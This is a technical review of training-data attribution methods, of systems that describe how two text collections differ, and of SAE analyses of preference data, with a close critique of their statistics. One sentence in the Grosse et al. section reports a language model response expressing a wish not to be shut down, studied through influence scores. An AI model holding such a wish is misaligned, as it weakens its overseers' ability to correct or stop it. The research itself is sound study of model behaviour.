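In the digit experiment, the first version of relative influence raised the number of different top examples from 2,704 to 8,582, and their average probability from 17% to 93%. For "Vasyukov", the top names became Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov. Barshan and colleagues also removed the top example for each of 100 test digits and retrained the classifier:

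| How they chose the removed example | Rise in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in losses on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, second version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Selecting examples by relative influence therefore reduced the effect on the test digit by about a fifth and the side effects roughly tenfold. The standard errors on the test losses are around 0.0025, so even the reduction of a fifth is uncertain. Barshan and colleagues describe the new lists as more intuitive, but they did no user study, and an example that looks similar need not be influential. Removing the nearest neighbour had only about half the effect of removing the most influential example.

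Relative influence also doesn't account for the size of the effect. In the two-parameter model, an example with gradient (0.001, 0) would have a relative influence of 1 on the first test input and rank above both of the others, even though removing it would change almost nothing.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Koh and Liang had shown that influence estimates could match retraining in a small image network with 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) used a similar setup to check two groups of training examples for each of several test digits: the 100 with the highest influence scores and 100 from around the 30th percentile. They removed the examples one at a time and continued training to measure the real effects. The estimates matched these effects well for the top 100 but much less well at the 30th percentile. Checking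 only the top examples would therefore have made the method look more accurate than it was.

Part of that drop probably comes from the narrow range of scores at the 30th percentile. The more serious problem is that an example whose influence is underestimated never reaches the top of the list. Retraining without the listed examples can't detect that omission, though it can expose examples that don't belong there.

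In deeper networks, the estimates were often poor even for the examples ranked most influential. For the digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects over the top 40 examples was 0.87 in the small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50. On the much larger ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. Retraining itself was unreliable at that scale. Two more rounds of training on the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single picture.

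Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, avoided both problems in a small experiment. They picked 50 of 1,024 training texts at random before computing any scores, then trained GPT-2 small on all the texts and again with each of the 50 removed in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs, and averaged the results. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.40 for their method and 0.36 for an earlier one. The scores therefore contain some information about ordinary examples, but not enough to trust small differences in rank. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

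Averaging matters because the ranking depends on the training run. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small network on the same 1,000 digits from different random starting weights. The top 10% of examples by influence function overlapped by only 26% between runs, compared with 10% expected by chance. When they measured influence by removing each example and retraining, the overlap was 19%. An example can be influential in one run and not in the next, and a better formula would not fix this. K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many states of the model. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects language models, uses five seeds and treats a document's rank as reliable only if it recurs in a substantial fraction of them.

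### The most influential group

Even perfect scores for single examples would not show which group of examples matters most. K and Søgaard describe two nearly identical points that hold a classifier's boundary in place. Removing either one barely moves the boundary, because the other still holds it, but removing both moves it a long way.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work this out for linear regression, where exact formulas exist. Each data point has a *leverage* $h$ between 0 and 1, which is high if its inputs are unusual. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of a point, then

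$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Suppose a dataset contains two copies of point A, each with leverage 0.01, and two copies of point B, each with leverage 0.45. Removing one A changes a prediction by 5, and removing one B changes it by 1. Ranking the points by the effect of removing each one alone puts both A's first. But removing both A's changes the prediction by about 10.1, while removing both B's changes it by 11.

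Hu and colleagues call this *amplification*. In the opposite case, *cancellation*, removing either of two points alone changes the prediction in the same direction, but removing both has less effect than removing just one. In linear regression, influence functions also underestimate the effect of removing a single point. The real effect is the estimated influence divided by $1-h$, so the estimate is too low by a factor of almost two for B and only slightly too low for A. Outliers can therefore top a list even though the method understates the effects of those with unusual inputs.

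One remedy is to remove the top example, refit the model, recompute all the scores and repeat. In a regression, a classification task and a small neural network, this found groups that were more influential than those from a single ranking, at every group size Hu and colleagues tried. It handles some cases of cancellation, but it would still fail on the A and B example because it would remove an A first and never put it back. Checking every possible group would avoid this, but the number of groups grows exponentially with their size.

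### How much the top examples explain in language models

A language model learns from so many overlapping texts that it probably learns most things from groups of texts rather than single ones. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training texts ranked as most influential include those that taught a small language model a particular thing. They removed every sentence they could find with a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both Warsaw and Poland, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. For test items that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

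The share of top-ranked sentences with the relevant property varied widely by property. With the best method for each, it was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about half for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. These figures come from ranking sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than a wrong one, which requires knowing both answers. For reflexives, a standard word-matching search found sentences with the property every time.

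For the facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of those single mentions may be genuine influences. Filtering out the sentences that seemed most relevant reduced accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could answer many of the questions without them. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their normalisation, which, like *RelatIF*, stops examples with large gradients from dominating. In a very short text, a single name can determine most of the gradient's direction, so normalisation favoured these fragments instead.

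The sources of a fact are harder to find when more training documents state it. Yu and colleagues taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, so they knew which documents contained each one. For each fact, they checked as many top-ranked documents as there were documents stating it. With one document per fact, EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to influence functions, found the right document 70% of the time. With 50 per fact, it found 45% of them. The share found by another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%, and adding documents that only resembled the question reduced it to almost zero.

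Yu and colleagues reversed much of the decline by changing the loss, so the information was still in the gradients. Some decline might be expected anyway, because removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact should hardly matter. The factor $1-p$, which ranks mislabelled examples higher, also ranks well-learned ones lower. Once the model confidently predicts the words that state a fact, their gradient almost disappears, and the gradient from the rest of the document outweighs it. Dropping that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

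Natural behaviours seem to have even more scattered sources. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the test text. In a scan of millions of sequences, that 1% is tens of thousands, far more than anyone would read. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that influence was spread more evenly in a 35-billion-parameter model, where the top 5% of documents accounted for about 20% of the positive influence.

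The individual scores were small too. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the model's whole response by $e$, or about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight test texts on the largest model. No sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1, an increase of about 11%, were rare. They conclude that these responses came from the combined effect of many examples. Their percentages leave out negative influence, and they suspect this understates the concentration because many small positive and negative effects may cancel.

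Li and colleagues measured the spread more directly by removing top-ranked texts from a corpus of 232,585 and retraining GPT-2 small. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Across ten test texts, removing the top 128 raised perplexity by an average of 0.87, removing the top 1% raised it by 2.87, and removing the top quarter raised it by 13.1. The top 128 had a large effect for their number, but only about 7% of the effect of the top quarter. Shorter training doesn't explain the rise, because removing the bottom quarter shortened training equally and lowered perplexity by 4.2. A short list can be more useful when the behaviour has a few specific sources. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that plants false facts in training data, retraining without the top ten examples per entity made the false answers rarer.

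All these rankings cover only the texts that researchers chose to score. Calculating a gradient for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Grosse and colleagues first tried keeping only sequences that shared distinctive words with the test text. This favours word overlap over other kinds of connection, which is a serious bias because one of their main findings was that the top sequences for larger models shared a theme with the test text but few of its words. For a response expressing a wish not to be shut down, the most influential sequence for the largest model was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part from his crew. For most of their experiments they therefore scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, still only a fraction of the training data.

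They also usually left sequences out of their printed lists if the influence came almost entirely from a handful of words. Such sequences often looked irrelevant, but the researchers didn't know whether they were errors or real influences. Looking irrelevant is weak evidence of an error. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues compared an influence method with a search for texts that the model represents similarly. A language model rated the similar texts 2.83 out of 5 on average for relevance to the question, against 2.49 for the texts from the influence method. But one extra training step on the texts from the influence method raised the probability of the 7-billion-parameter model's answer almost four times as much.

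## Describing how two collections of text differ

A description of how two collections of text differ is much easier to check than a list of influential training texts. Checking the list properly requires retraining the model, but anyone can check a description by taking ordinary texts from both collections and counting how often it holds in each. The system in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) generates descriptions mostly from extreme texts and tests them on random ones. The two collections could be, for example, inputs that do and don't activate a neuron, or tweets on one subject from two different years.

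### Extreme texts for proposing, random pairs for checking

The system has three steps.

1. A classifier learns to predict which collection each text comes from, and the system ranks the texts by the classifier's confidence.
2. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gets five texts from each collection and completes a sentence about how they differ. The texts come from the most confidently classified 5%, the top 20% or the whole collection. Ten random draws from each of these three pools, with two completions per draw, give 60 descriptions.
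3. A question-answering model tests each description on 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection. The system returns the five descriptions with the highest scores.

For a pair with text $x_1$ from one collection and $x_0$ from the other, let $V(x_1, x_0)$ be 1 if the model judges that the description fits $x_1$ better, and 0 otherwise. The score for the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(x_1, x_0) - V(x_0, x_1) + 1\big].$$

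The score is 1 if the description picks out the right text, 0 if it picks out the wrong one, and 0.5 if the model gives the same answer in both orders. A useless description therefore averages 0.5, even if the model tends to answer yes to everything.

Zhong and colleagues use extreme texts because the collections may overlap, so even the best description may not fit every text in its collection, and a prompt full of exceptions could confuse GPT-3. Exceptions are a real problem with only five texts per side. Suppose a property holds for 30% of one collection and 10% of the other. If five texts were drawn at random from each, the sample from the second collection would show the property at least as often as the sample from the first about a third of the time. With 25 texts per side, this would happen only about 5% of the time. This reason for using extremes is weaker now, because GPT-3 could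 take only 2,048 tokens and newer models accept far longer prompts.

### What the 54 tasks tested

The researchers tested the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described one of the classes. They rated how closely the system's descriptions matched the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had produced each. The table counts descriptions with the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one.

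| Version of the system | Highest-ranked description was close | At least one of five was close |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, no checking | 6% | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, with checking | 20% | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with checking | 44% | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned, with checking | 59% | 76% |

Checking descriptions on random pairs of texts raised the success rate from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning GPT-3 to write such descriptions raised it to 61%. The researchers didn't systematically test whether checking still helped after fine-tuning, though they saw it filter out descriptions that were unrelated or based on a single text.

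None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the extreme texts. The versions differ in GPT-3's size and training and in whether they check the descriptions, but they all use the same percentiles. The paper also doesn't report how many of the successful descriptions came from the top 5%, the top 20% or the whole collection. The results support checking descriptions on ordinary texts, but they don't show that proposing them from extreme texts is better than proposing them from random ones.

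The success rates may be slightly too low, because raters compared the system's descriptions with human descriptions that were assumed to be correct. For example, several groups had used one of the datasets to test whether models can recognise subjective writing. The system described that dataset's "objective" class as plot summaries of films. The raters marked this as unrelated to the human description, even though the dataset's creators had taken those sentences from plot summaries.

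### Rare hyperlinks and a common difference in length

An invented example shows how the two kinds of sampling work together. Collection A has 1,000 messages, 60 of which contain a hyperlink, while no message in collection B contains one. A's messages also tend to be longer. When one message is drawn at random from each collection, the message from A is longer 70% of the time.

A hyperlink is a perfect sign that a message comes from A, so the classifier may well be most confident about those 60 messages. If so, they fill the extreme sample:

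| Messages from A that GPT-3 may get | Number | With a hyperlink | Average number with a hyperlink among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Top 20% | 200 | 60 | 1.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 0.3 |

GPT-3 will almost certainly propose "contains a hyperlink" from the top 5%. On random pairs, this description scores 1 when A's message has a hyperlink and 0.5 when it doesn't, for an average of

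$$0.06 \times 1 + 0.94 \times 0.5 = 0.53.$$

"Is longer" is right in 70% of pairs and wrong in the rest, so it scores 0.70. With 400 pairs, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. If GPT-3 proposes both descriptions, checking them will rank the common difference well above the rare one.

But a rare difference can be real and matter to someone who uses the data even if its score is low, because the random-pair score measures only how well a description separates typical texts. Zhong and colleagues ran their system on a real collection of spam and ordinary text messages, and it reported that the spam had more hyperlinks. They then took ten messages about their own research that contained web addresses and gave them to a spam filter trained on the same data. The filter classified all ten as spam, but none after they removed the addresses.

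Checking also can't add a description that GPT-3 never proposed. Suppose the messages with hyperlinks are no longer than B's, so the top 5% shows no difference in length and the top 20% shows too little of one. Only the 20 completions based on the whole collection could then include "is longer". If each had a 5% chance of including it, independently of the others, there would be a 36% chance that none did. If all 60 completions had used random texts, that chance would be 5%. Without "is longer" on the list, the system might rank "is more formal" first with a score of 0.58, and the score would not indicate that a better description existed.

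If the classifier picked the right message in 85% of new pairs and the best description did so in only 58%, the list of descriptions would be missing something, though it might be a combination of many small differences rather than one large one.

### D5 and its larger checks

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes D5, the successor to this system. The user also states a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, so that D5 can ignore irrelevant differences. D5 gives the language model up to 25 texts from each collection. It starts with the top 5% of texts, then repeats with the top 20% and the whole collection until it has 60 descriptions.

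When D5 chooses texts for a prompt, it also limits how much more often any single word can appear on one side than on the other, to about six extra appearances for 25 texts. This is meant to stop the model from proposing trivial differences such as "uses the word *hey* more often". In the invented example, if every hyperlink contained the word "http", no more than about six of A's 25 messages could contain a hyperlink, which would leave room for other differences even in the top 5%.

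To check a description, D5 has a language model judge whether the description fits each text. It then subtracts the share of texts that fit in one collection from the share that fit in the other. For a property that a text either has or lacks, this difference $d$ corresponds to a random-pair score of $(1+d)/2$. The difference for hyperlinks is 0.06, which again gives a score of 0.53.

D5 uses a different decision rule and keeps every description whose difference is statistically significant at the 0.001 level. A couple of hundred texts per side would be enough for the hyperlinks to pass, so D5 would report both hyperlinks and length if the model proposed both. This rule suits someone looking for rare problems in the data, but many of the differences it reports may be too small to matter.

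D5 was tested on 300 artificial problems with known answers, with GPT-4 proposing the descriptions and the goal included in the prompt. It found the right description 27% of the time with checking and 8% without. When descriptions similar to the right one also counted, the figures were 53% and 24%. These problems couldn't test the use of extreme texts, because each collection contained only ten texts, too few to select a top 5%.

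Zhong and colleagues also applied D5 to 675 real comparisons, which produced 3,296 descriptions. They chose 21 for crowd workers to check on texts that the system had never used, and 13 passed a test designed to keep false discoveries below 10%. One of the 13 was that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The researchers picked descriptions that seemed relevant and likely to pass, so 13 out of 21 isn't a success rate for all 3,296.

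For all 13, the language model's estimate of the difference was larger than the crowd workers', with averages of 0.29 and 0.12. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select results that look strong and then test them on new data. The crowd workers could also choose "neutral" or "confusing", which pulls their averages towards the middle. Even so, the automatic estimates seem better for ranking descriptions, where their correlation with the human estimates was 0.71, than for measuring the size of a difference. A difference of 0.12 corresponds to a random-pair score of only 0.56, so most of these confirmed differences would be little help in telling which collection a particular text came from.

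### Later changes to the sampling

Later systems choose texts for the proposing step differently. In *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the system scores each text along some direction, draws texts uniformly from the whole dataset and sorts them by score. A language model then proposes what makes a text more likely to appear late in the list, and the system keeps the proposals that correlate best with the scores.

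This system also partly addresses the problem of missing descriptions. It repeatedly removes the least useful description, finds a new direction that improves the fit alongside the remaining ones, and obtains a description of it. Once "contains a hyperlink" is on the list, another direction for hyperlinks adds almost nothing, so the search should move towards length. In tests with known answers, repeating these steps improved the results. The system can still miss differences that the numerical representation of the texts barely captures or that the language model fails to put into words.

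Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the sampling step more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their system, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which party a speaker belongs to. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. By default, the language model gets ten texts from the top tenth of the feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth.

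On a small set of Wikipedia articles, descriptions based on the top tenth of examples were too narrow. For example, a feature that fired on articles about European leaders in general might get the label "articles about Napoleon". The researchers therefore widened the range to the top fifth for that dataset and to the top half for a set of bills from the US Congress. They chose the width partly by how specific they wanted the descriptions to be.

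They also compared their default with the more common practice of pairing the very strongest texts with random ones. On 100 features from restaurant reviews, the two methods had similar F1 scores, but descriptions based on the strongest texts had higher precision and lower recall. Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern for features of language models. However, the scores cover only texts from the top and bottom tenths of the activation range, so they don't measure how well either kind of description fits the texts in between.

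A better test is whether the descriptions still predict the outcome on new texts. Across three datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions from HypotheSAEs did, compared with 24 of 60 from the 2024 system. The two systems differ in much more than their sampling, so this doesn't show which sampling method is better. HypotheSAEs can also show, as a classifier could, that some differences may have been missed. On speeches from Congress, cutting the full set of features down to 20 reduced accuracy, but replacing those 20 with written descriptions did not. Movva and colleagues suggest there may have been more than 20 differences to find.

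The threshold for calling a difference real also varies. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a language model check each proposed difference on the documents in both datasets, and counts it as valid if the gap is more than one percentage point. With 1,000 documents per dataset, a property present in 20% of both underlying populations would pass this test by chance about 29% of the time. A statistically significant difference can also have an uninteresting cause, such as one collection being newer than the other. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for such factors when they select features, before a language model describes them.

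The most thorough alternative to choosing extreme texts is to sample from every topic. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare a model's answers before and after someone modifies it. Both versions answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic. For each topic, a language model gets about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of one difference. Another model then uses that description to guess which version wrote each answer in a new set, and the researchers correct for the number of descriptions they test.

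To test whether the method could recover a known difference, the researchers instructed one version to adopt a particular personality and used prompts about other personalities. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personalities. At least one topic revealed the right personality in every run, and on average 65% of topics did. The test was fairly easy because such an instruction can affect almost every answer.

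A more realistic case was a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about 135 personality traits and opinions revealed no confirmed differences, but prompts about people and other named subjects revealed an average of ten across 50 topics, with the modified model giving vaguer and less accurate answers. The differences were small, averaging 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A sample dominated by other kinds of prompt could easily have missed them.

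Sampling by topic works best when a rare difference is concentrated in a few topics. If the messages in collection A were split equally among ten topics and all 60 hyperlinks were in one topic, about 12 of 20 messages sampled from that topic would contain a hyperlink. If the hyperlinks were spread evenly, each sample of 20 would contain about one, and a language model would probably ignore it. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures because it looks at typical answers. For rare differences like these, the extreme sample in the 2022 system is more likely to produce the right description, even though that description would then score low on the random pairs.

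## Preference data explained from the response pairs that differ most

A preference dataset consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose but usually not why. A reward model can learn to predict these choices, but its score doesn't show what people preferred about the responses they chose. In October 2025, Movva and colleagues proposed a way to find this out from the data, using an SAE and a few strongly contrasting pairs.

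A dataset's *measurable preferences* are the ways its paired responses differ, and its *expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which response people chose. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, no number of votes can show whether people would have preferred a traditional one.

### From two responses to 32 signed features

The method has four steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the list for response B from the list for response A gives one list per pair.
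2. An SAE learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are nonzero for a typical pair.
3. A language model describes each feature from five pairs drawn from the top 5% of its values.
4. A regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices.

Each feature measures a signed difference between the two responses. A feature for emojis would be positive if response A used more of them, negative if response B did, and zero if they used the same number. An ordinary SAE can't produce negative activations, so a zero could mean either that neither response used emojis or that B used more. When Movva and colleagues tried one, it learned many differences twice, once for each direction.

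For the last step, let $z$ be the feature's value for a pair and $\ell$ the difference in word count. The regression estimates

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\beta$ measures the feature's relation to people's choices among pairs with the same difference in length. Movva and colleagues translate this into a change in win rate, by comparing pairs where the feature is positive with pairs where it is negative. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the change for "refuses user's request" was −31 percentage points. Since the order of the responses was random, this means that the refusing response won about 35% of the time.

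The length control applies only to this regression, not to the selection of the five pairs the describing model reads. Response A might be much longer in all five, and the model might name the extra detail even if the feature tracks something else. The regression also includes only one feature at a time, so a feature might seem to predict choices only because it correlates with another. This second problem seems limited, because when the researchers put the ten strongest features for each of five datasets into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 still predicted choices significantly.

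### A test on 300 active pairs

To test a description, a second language model reads 300 new pairs and judges whether the description applies more to A (+1), more to B (−1) or to neither (0). The description's *fidelity* is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues draw the 300 pairs uniformly from all pairs where the feature is nonzero, so the feature is weaker in most of them than in the five used to write the description. This is a much better test than using only pairs where the feature is strong.

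The pass mark is low, however. A description passes if its correlation differs significantly from zero after correcting for testing 32 features. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which accounts for about 3% of the variance in the feature. On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed, and the average fidelity was 0.33, or about 11% of the variance. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a judge with three possible answers can't reproduce fine differences in strength.

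The scores are also slightly inflated. The describing model writes five candidate descriptions per feature, each from a different draw of five pairs, and the researchers keep the one with the highest fidelity. They report that same fidelity and use it for the significance test, and they don't mention rescoring the chosen description on new pairs. If the five candidates were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would add about 0.06 to an average of 0.33. A useless description would still rarely pass the test, but a weak one would pass much more often. With a true correlation of 0.15, a single description would pass about 28% of the time, while the best of five would pass about 80% of the time. The inflation would be smaller if all five candidates were scored on the same pairs, since their errors would overlap. Rescoring the chosen descriptions on 300 fresh pairs would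 remove it.

The test also leaves out every pair where the feature is zero. A typical pair has four of 32 features active, so the average feature is zero on seven pairs in eight. Suppose a feature is active on 1,600 of 10,000 pairs, and its description also distinguishes the responses in a fifth of the other 8,400, or 1,680 pairs. At least half of the pairs that fit the description would then not activate the feature, but its fidelity would be the same as if the description fit none of those 1,680.

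*HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for an earlier tool by Movva, Peng and colleagues, describes nearly the reverse arrangement. That tool scores a description on texts with zero activation as well as on active ones, but it takes the active ones from those with the highest activations. Combining the older tool's zero-activation texts with the newer study's uniform sampling would cover the whole range.

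### Predicting choices and explaining them

The main evidence that the features capture something people care about is that they predict which response people choose. Movva and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair in which A won above one in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with a range from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

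These numbers come from the features' values, and the descriptions play no part in them. If someone swapped all 32 descriptions at random, the AUC would still be 0.672. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva and colleagues had dealt with this gap through what they call a triangle inequality: if a feature predicts an outcome, a description of it does too, provided that its fidelity is high enough. For plain correlations, the condition is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the correlation between the feature and people's choices, and $b$ the description's fidelity. The description's own correlation with the choices is at least

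$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

which is above zero only if $a^2 + b^2 > 1$. With a fidelity of 0.33, the feature would have to correlate with people's choices at more than 0.94, and no single feature comes close. A typical description may well predict choices, but its fidelity doesn't guarantee it.

Direct tests of the descriptions are therefore more informative. In part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators wrote down why they chose a response. For 5,000 random pairs, a language model checked whether any of the pair's four active features matched the written reason. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% when it checked four random inactive features. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the high rate for inactive features suggests a lenient judge or very broad descriptions. A match also shows only that the annotator's reason and the description refer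 to the same difference between the responses, and, as the researchers point out, people often explain their own choices badly.

Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated all 47 predictive features as interpretable and 41 as helpful. They judged whether each description was clear and worth pursuing, and a wrong description could meet both criteria.

The strongest support comes from an analysis that Movva and colleagues ran for another purpose, comparing datasets. They had a language model apply 12 of the broader descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. This method doesn't use the SAE's values, and it includes pairs where the original feature would have been zero. Many of the descriptions clearly predicted choices, though not always in the same direction across datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. The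 researchers picked these 12 descriptions because they were interesting and general, so narrower ones might do worse.

### Refusals, sustainability and the rest of the range

The refusal feature shows why Movva and colleagues advise looking at pairs with a range of feature values. They confirmed that in pairs with large values, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and that annotators overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. The feature was active on 16% of LMArena pairs, but when they used a language model to search for explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8% of all pairs. At least 45% of the pairs on which the feature was active therefore contained no explicit refusal. Those pairs might involve partial refusals, warnings, vague answers or something unrelated, and they all count towards the −31 points.

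A description based on the most extreme pairs is good enough for some purposes. The researchers reversed the recorded choice for the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities didn't measurably change. The same reversals moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in LMArena's ratings. The description had to be right only for the pairs that were reversed, and the researchers had read some of those.

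Strong pairs also helped in estimating one person's taste. The feature on which Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With only a few of a person's choices to learn from, picking the pairs with the largest values of this feature improved predictions more than picking pairs at random, though the gain was small, at most 1.1 percentage points of AUC with 16 conversations per person. Larger values should help because, in a simple regression with noise variance $s^2$, the variance of an estimated slope is about $s^2/\sum z_i^2$, so one pair with a value of 3 gives as much information about the slope as nine pairs with a value of 1. This assumes that the feature means the same thing at 3 as at 1, which is fairly safe for bulleted lists.

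Another feature was described accurately but was easy to misinterpret. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were probably rejecting a digression. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The SAE's input is only the responses, so it can't distinguish relevant mentions of sustainability from irrelevant ones. More examples from any part of the range would help only if the reader also looked at the prompts.

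### Testing descriptions on the strongest pairs only

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the method to the preferences of language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters. They took 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better response. Their SAE had the same design, but they used more extreme pairs both to describe the features and to test the descriptions. The model that wrote the descriptions read the five pairs with the largest values, positive or negative, and the test used 100 other pairs that also had large values.

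With their SAE, 18 of 32 descriptions passed, compared with 4 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Movva and colleagues found similar counts, 19.6 for the SAE and 4.9 for PCA, but the two tests measure different things. The table illustrates the difference with an invented feature and a judge that always picks A or B.

| Pairs on which the invented feature is active | Share of active pairs | Size of the feature's value | Judge picks the right side |
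|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10% | 10 | 90% |
| Middle | 30% | 4 | 65% |
| Weakest | 60% | 1 | 50% |

If the 100 test pairs come from the strongest tenth, the judge will be right on about 90 of them. About 66 would be enough to pass, so the description passes easily, but the result doesn't show that the description is no better than a coin flip on 60% of pairs. On a uniform sample of active pairs, the judge is right 58.5% of the time and the fidelity is about 0.30. With 300 pairs, the description passes this test too. The uniform test is more informative here only if someone looks at the fidelity itself, because a count of significant descriptions would not reveal the problem in either study.

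Testing a description on 100 other strong pairs can show that it generalises beyond the five pairs it came from, because the larger set probably wouldn't share a topic that those five had in common by accident. But the test can't show what weaker values mean, and Wedgwood and colleagues compute each feature's change in win rate from every pair where the feature is nonzero, giving a tiny value the same weight as a huge one. On a feature for fulfilling sensitive requests instead of refusing, Claude's change in win rate was about four percentage points lower than people's. A gap that small could come largely from weak pairs on which nobody tested the description. The gap does agree with earlier work on how language models judge refusals, which is a better reason to believe it than the feature's test result.

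Testing on the stronger pairs does, however, make the comparison between SAEs and PCA fairer. A PCA direction gives almost every pair a nonzero value, so when Movva and colleagues sampled uniformly from nonzero pairs, they tested PCA's descriptions on practically the whole dataset and the SAE's on only about an eighth of it, which made the test harder for PCA. Wedgwood and colleagues tested both methods on large values, and the SAE still led 18 to 4. The SAE's features therefore seem easier to describe, at least at the extremes.

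Their other methods show again that features can predict choices without having good descriptions. A small neural network trained to predict the judges' choices produced features with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, versus 0.61 to 0.66 for the SAE. But of the 32 features the researchers extracted from it, at most six had descriptions that passed. The network also used the prompt, which the SAE didn't, so the gap in AUC doesn't come only from giving up interpretable features.

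### Strong contrasts in the data itself

Selection can also happen before anyone computes a feature. Movva and colleagues kept a pair of Reddit comments only if the preferred one had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They would keep a pair with 12 and 6 upvotes but drop one with 500 and 300. They were following the advice of the dataset's creators, who wanted a clearer separation between winners and losers. The filter is a reasonable way to reduce noise, since a small gap in upvotes may just reflect which comment more people saw. But it also means that any win rate computed afterwards describes only pairs with a large relative gap in upvotes. The reward model did best on the Reddit dataset, with an AUC of 0.833, and the filter may be part of the reason.

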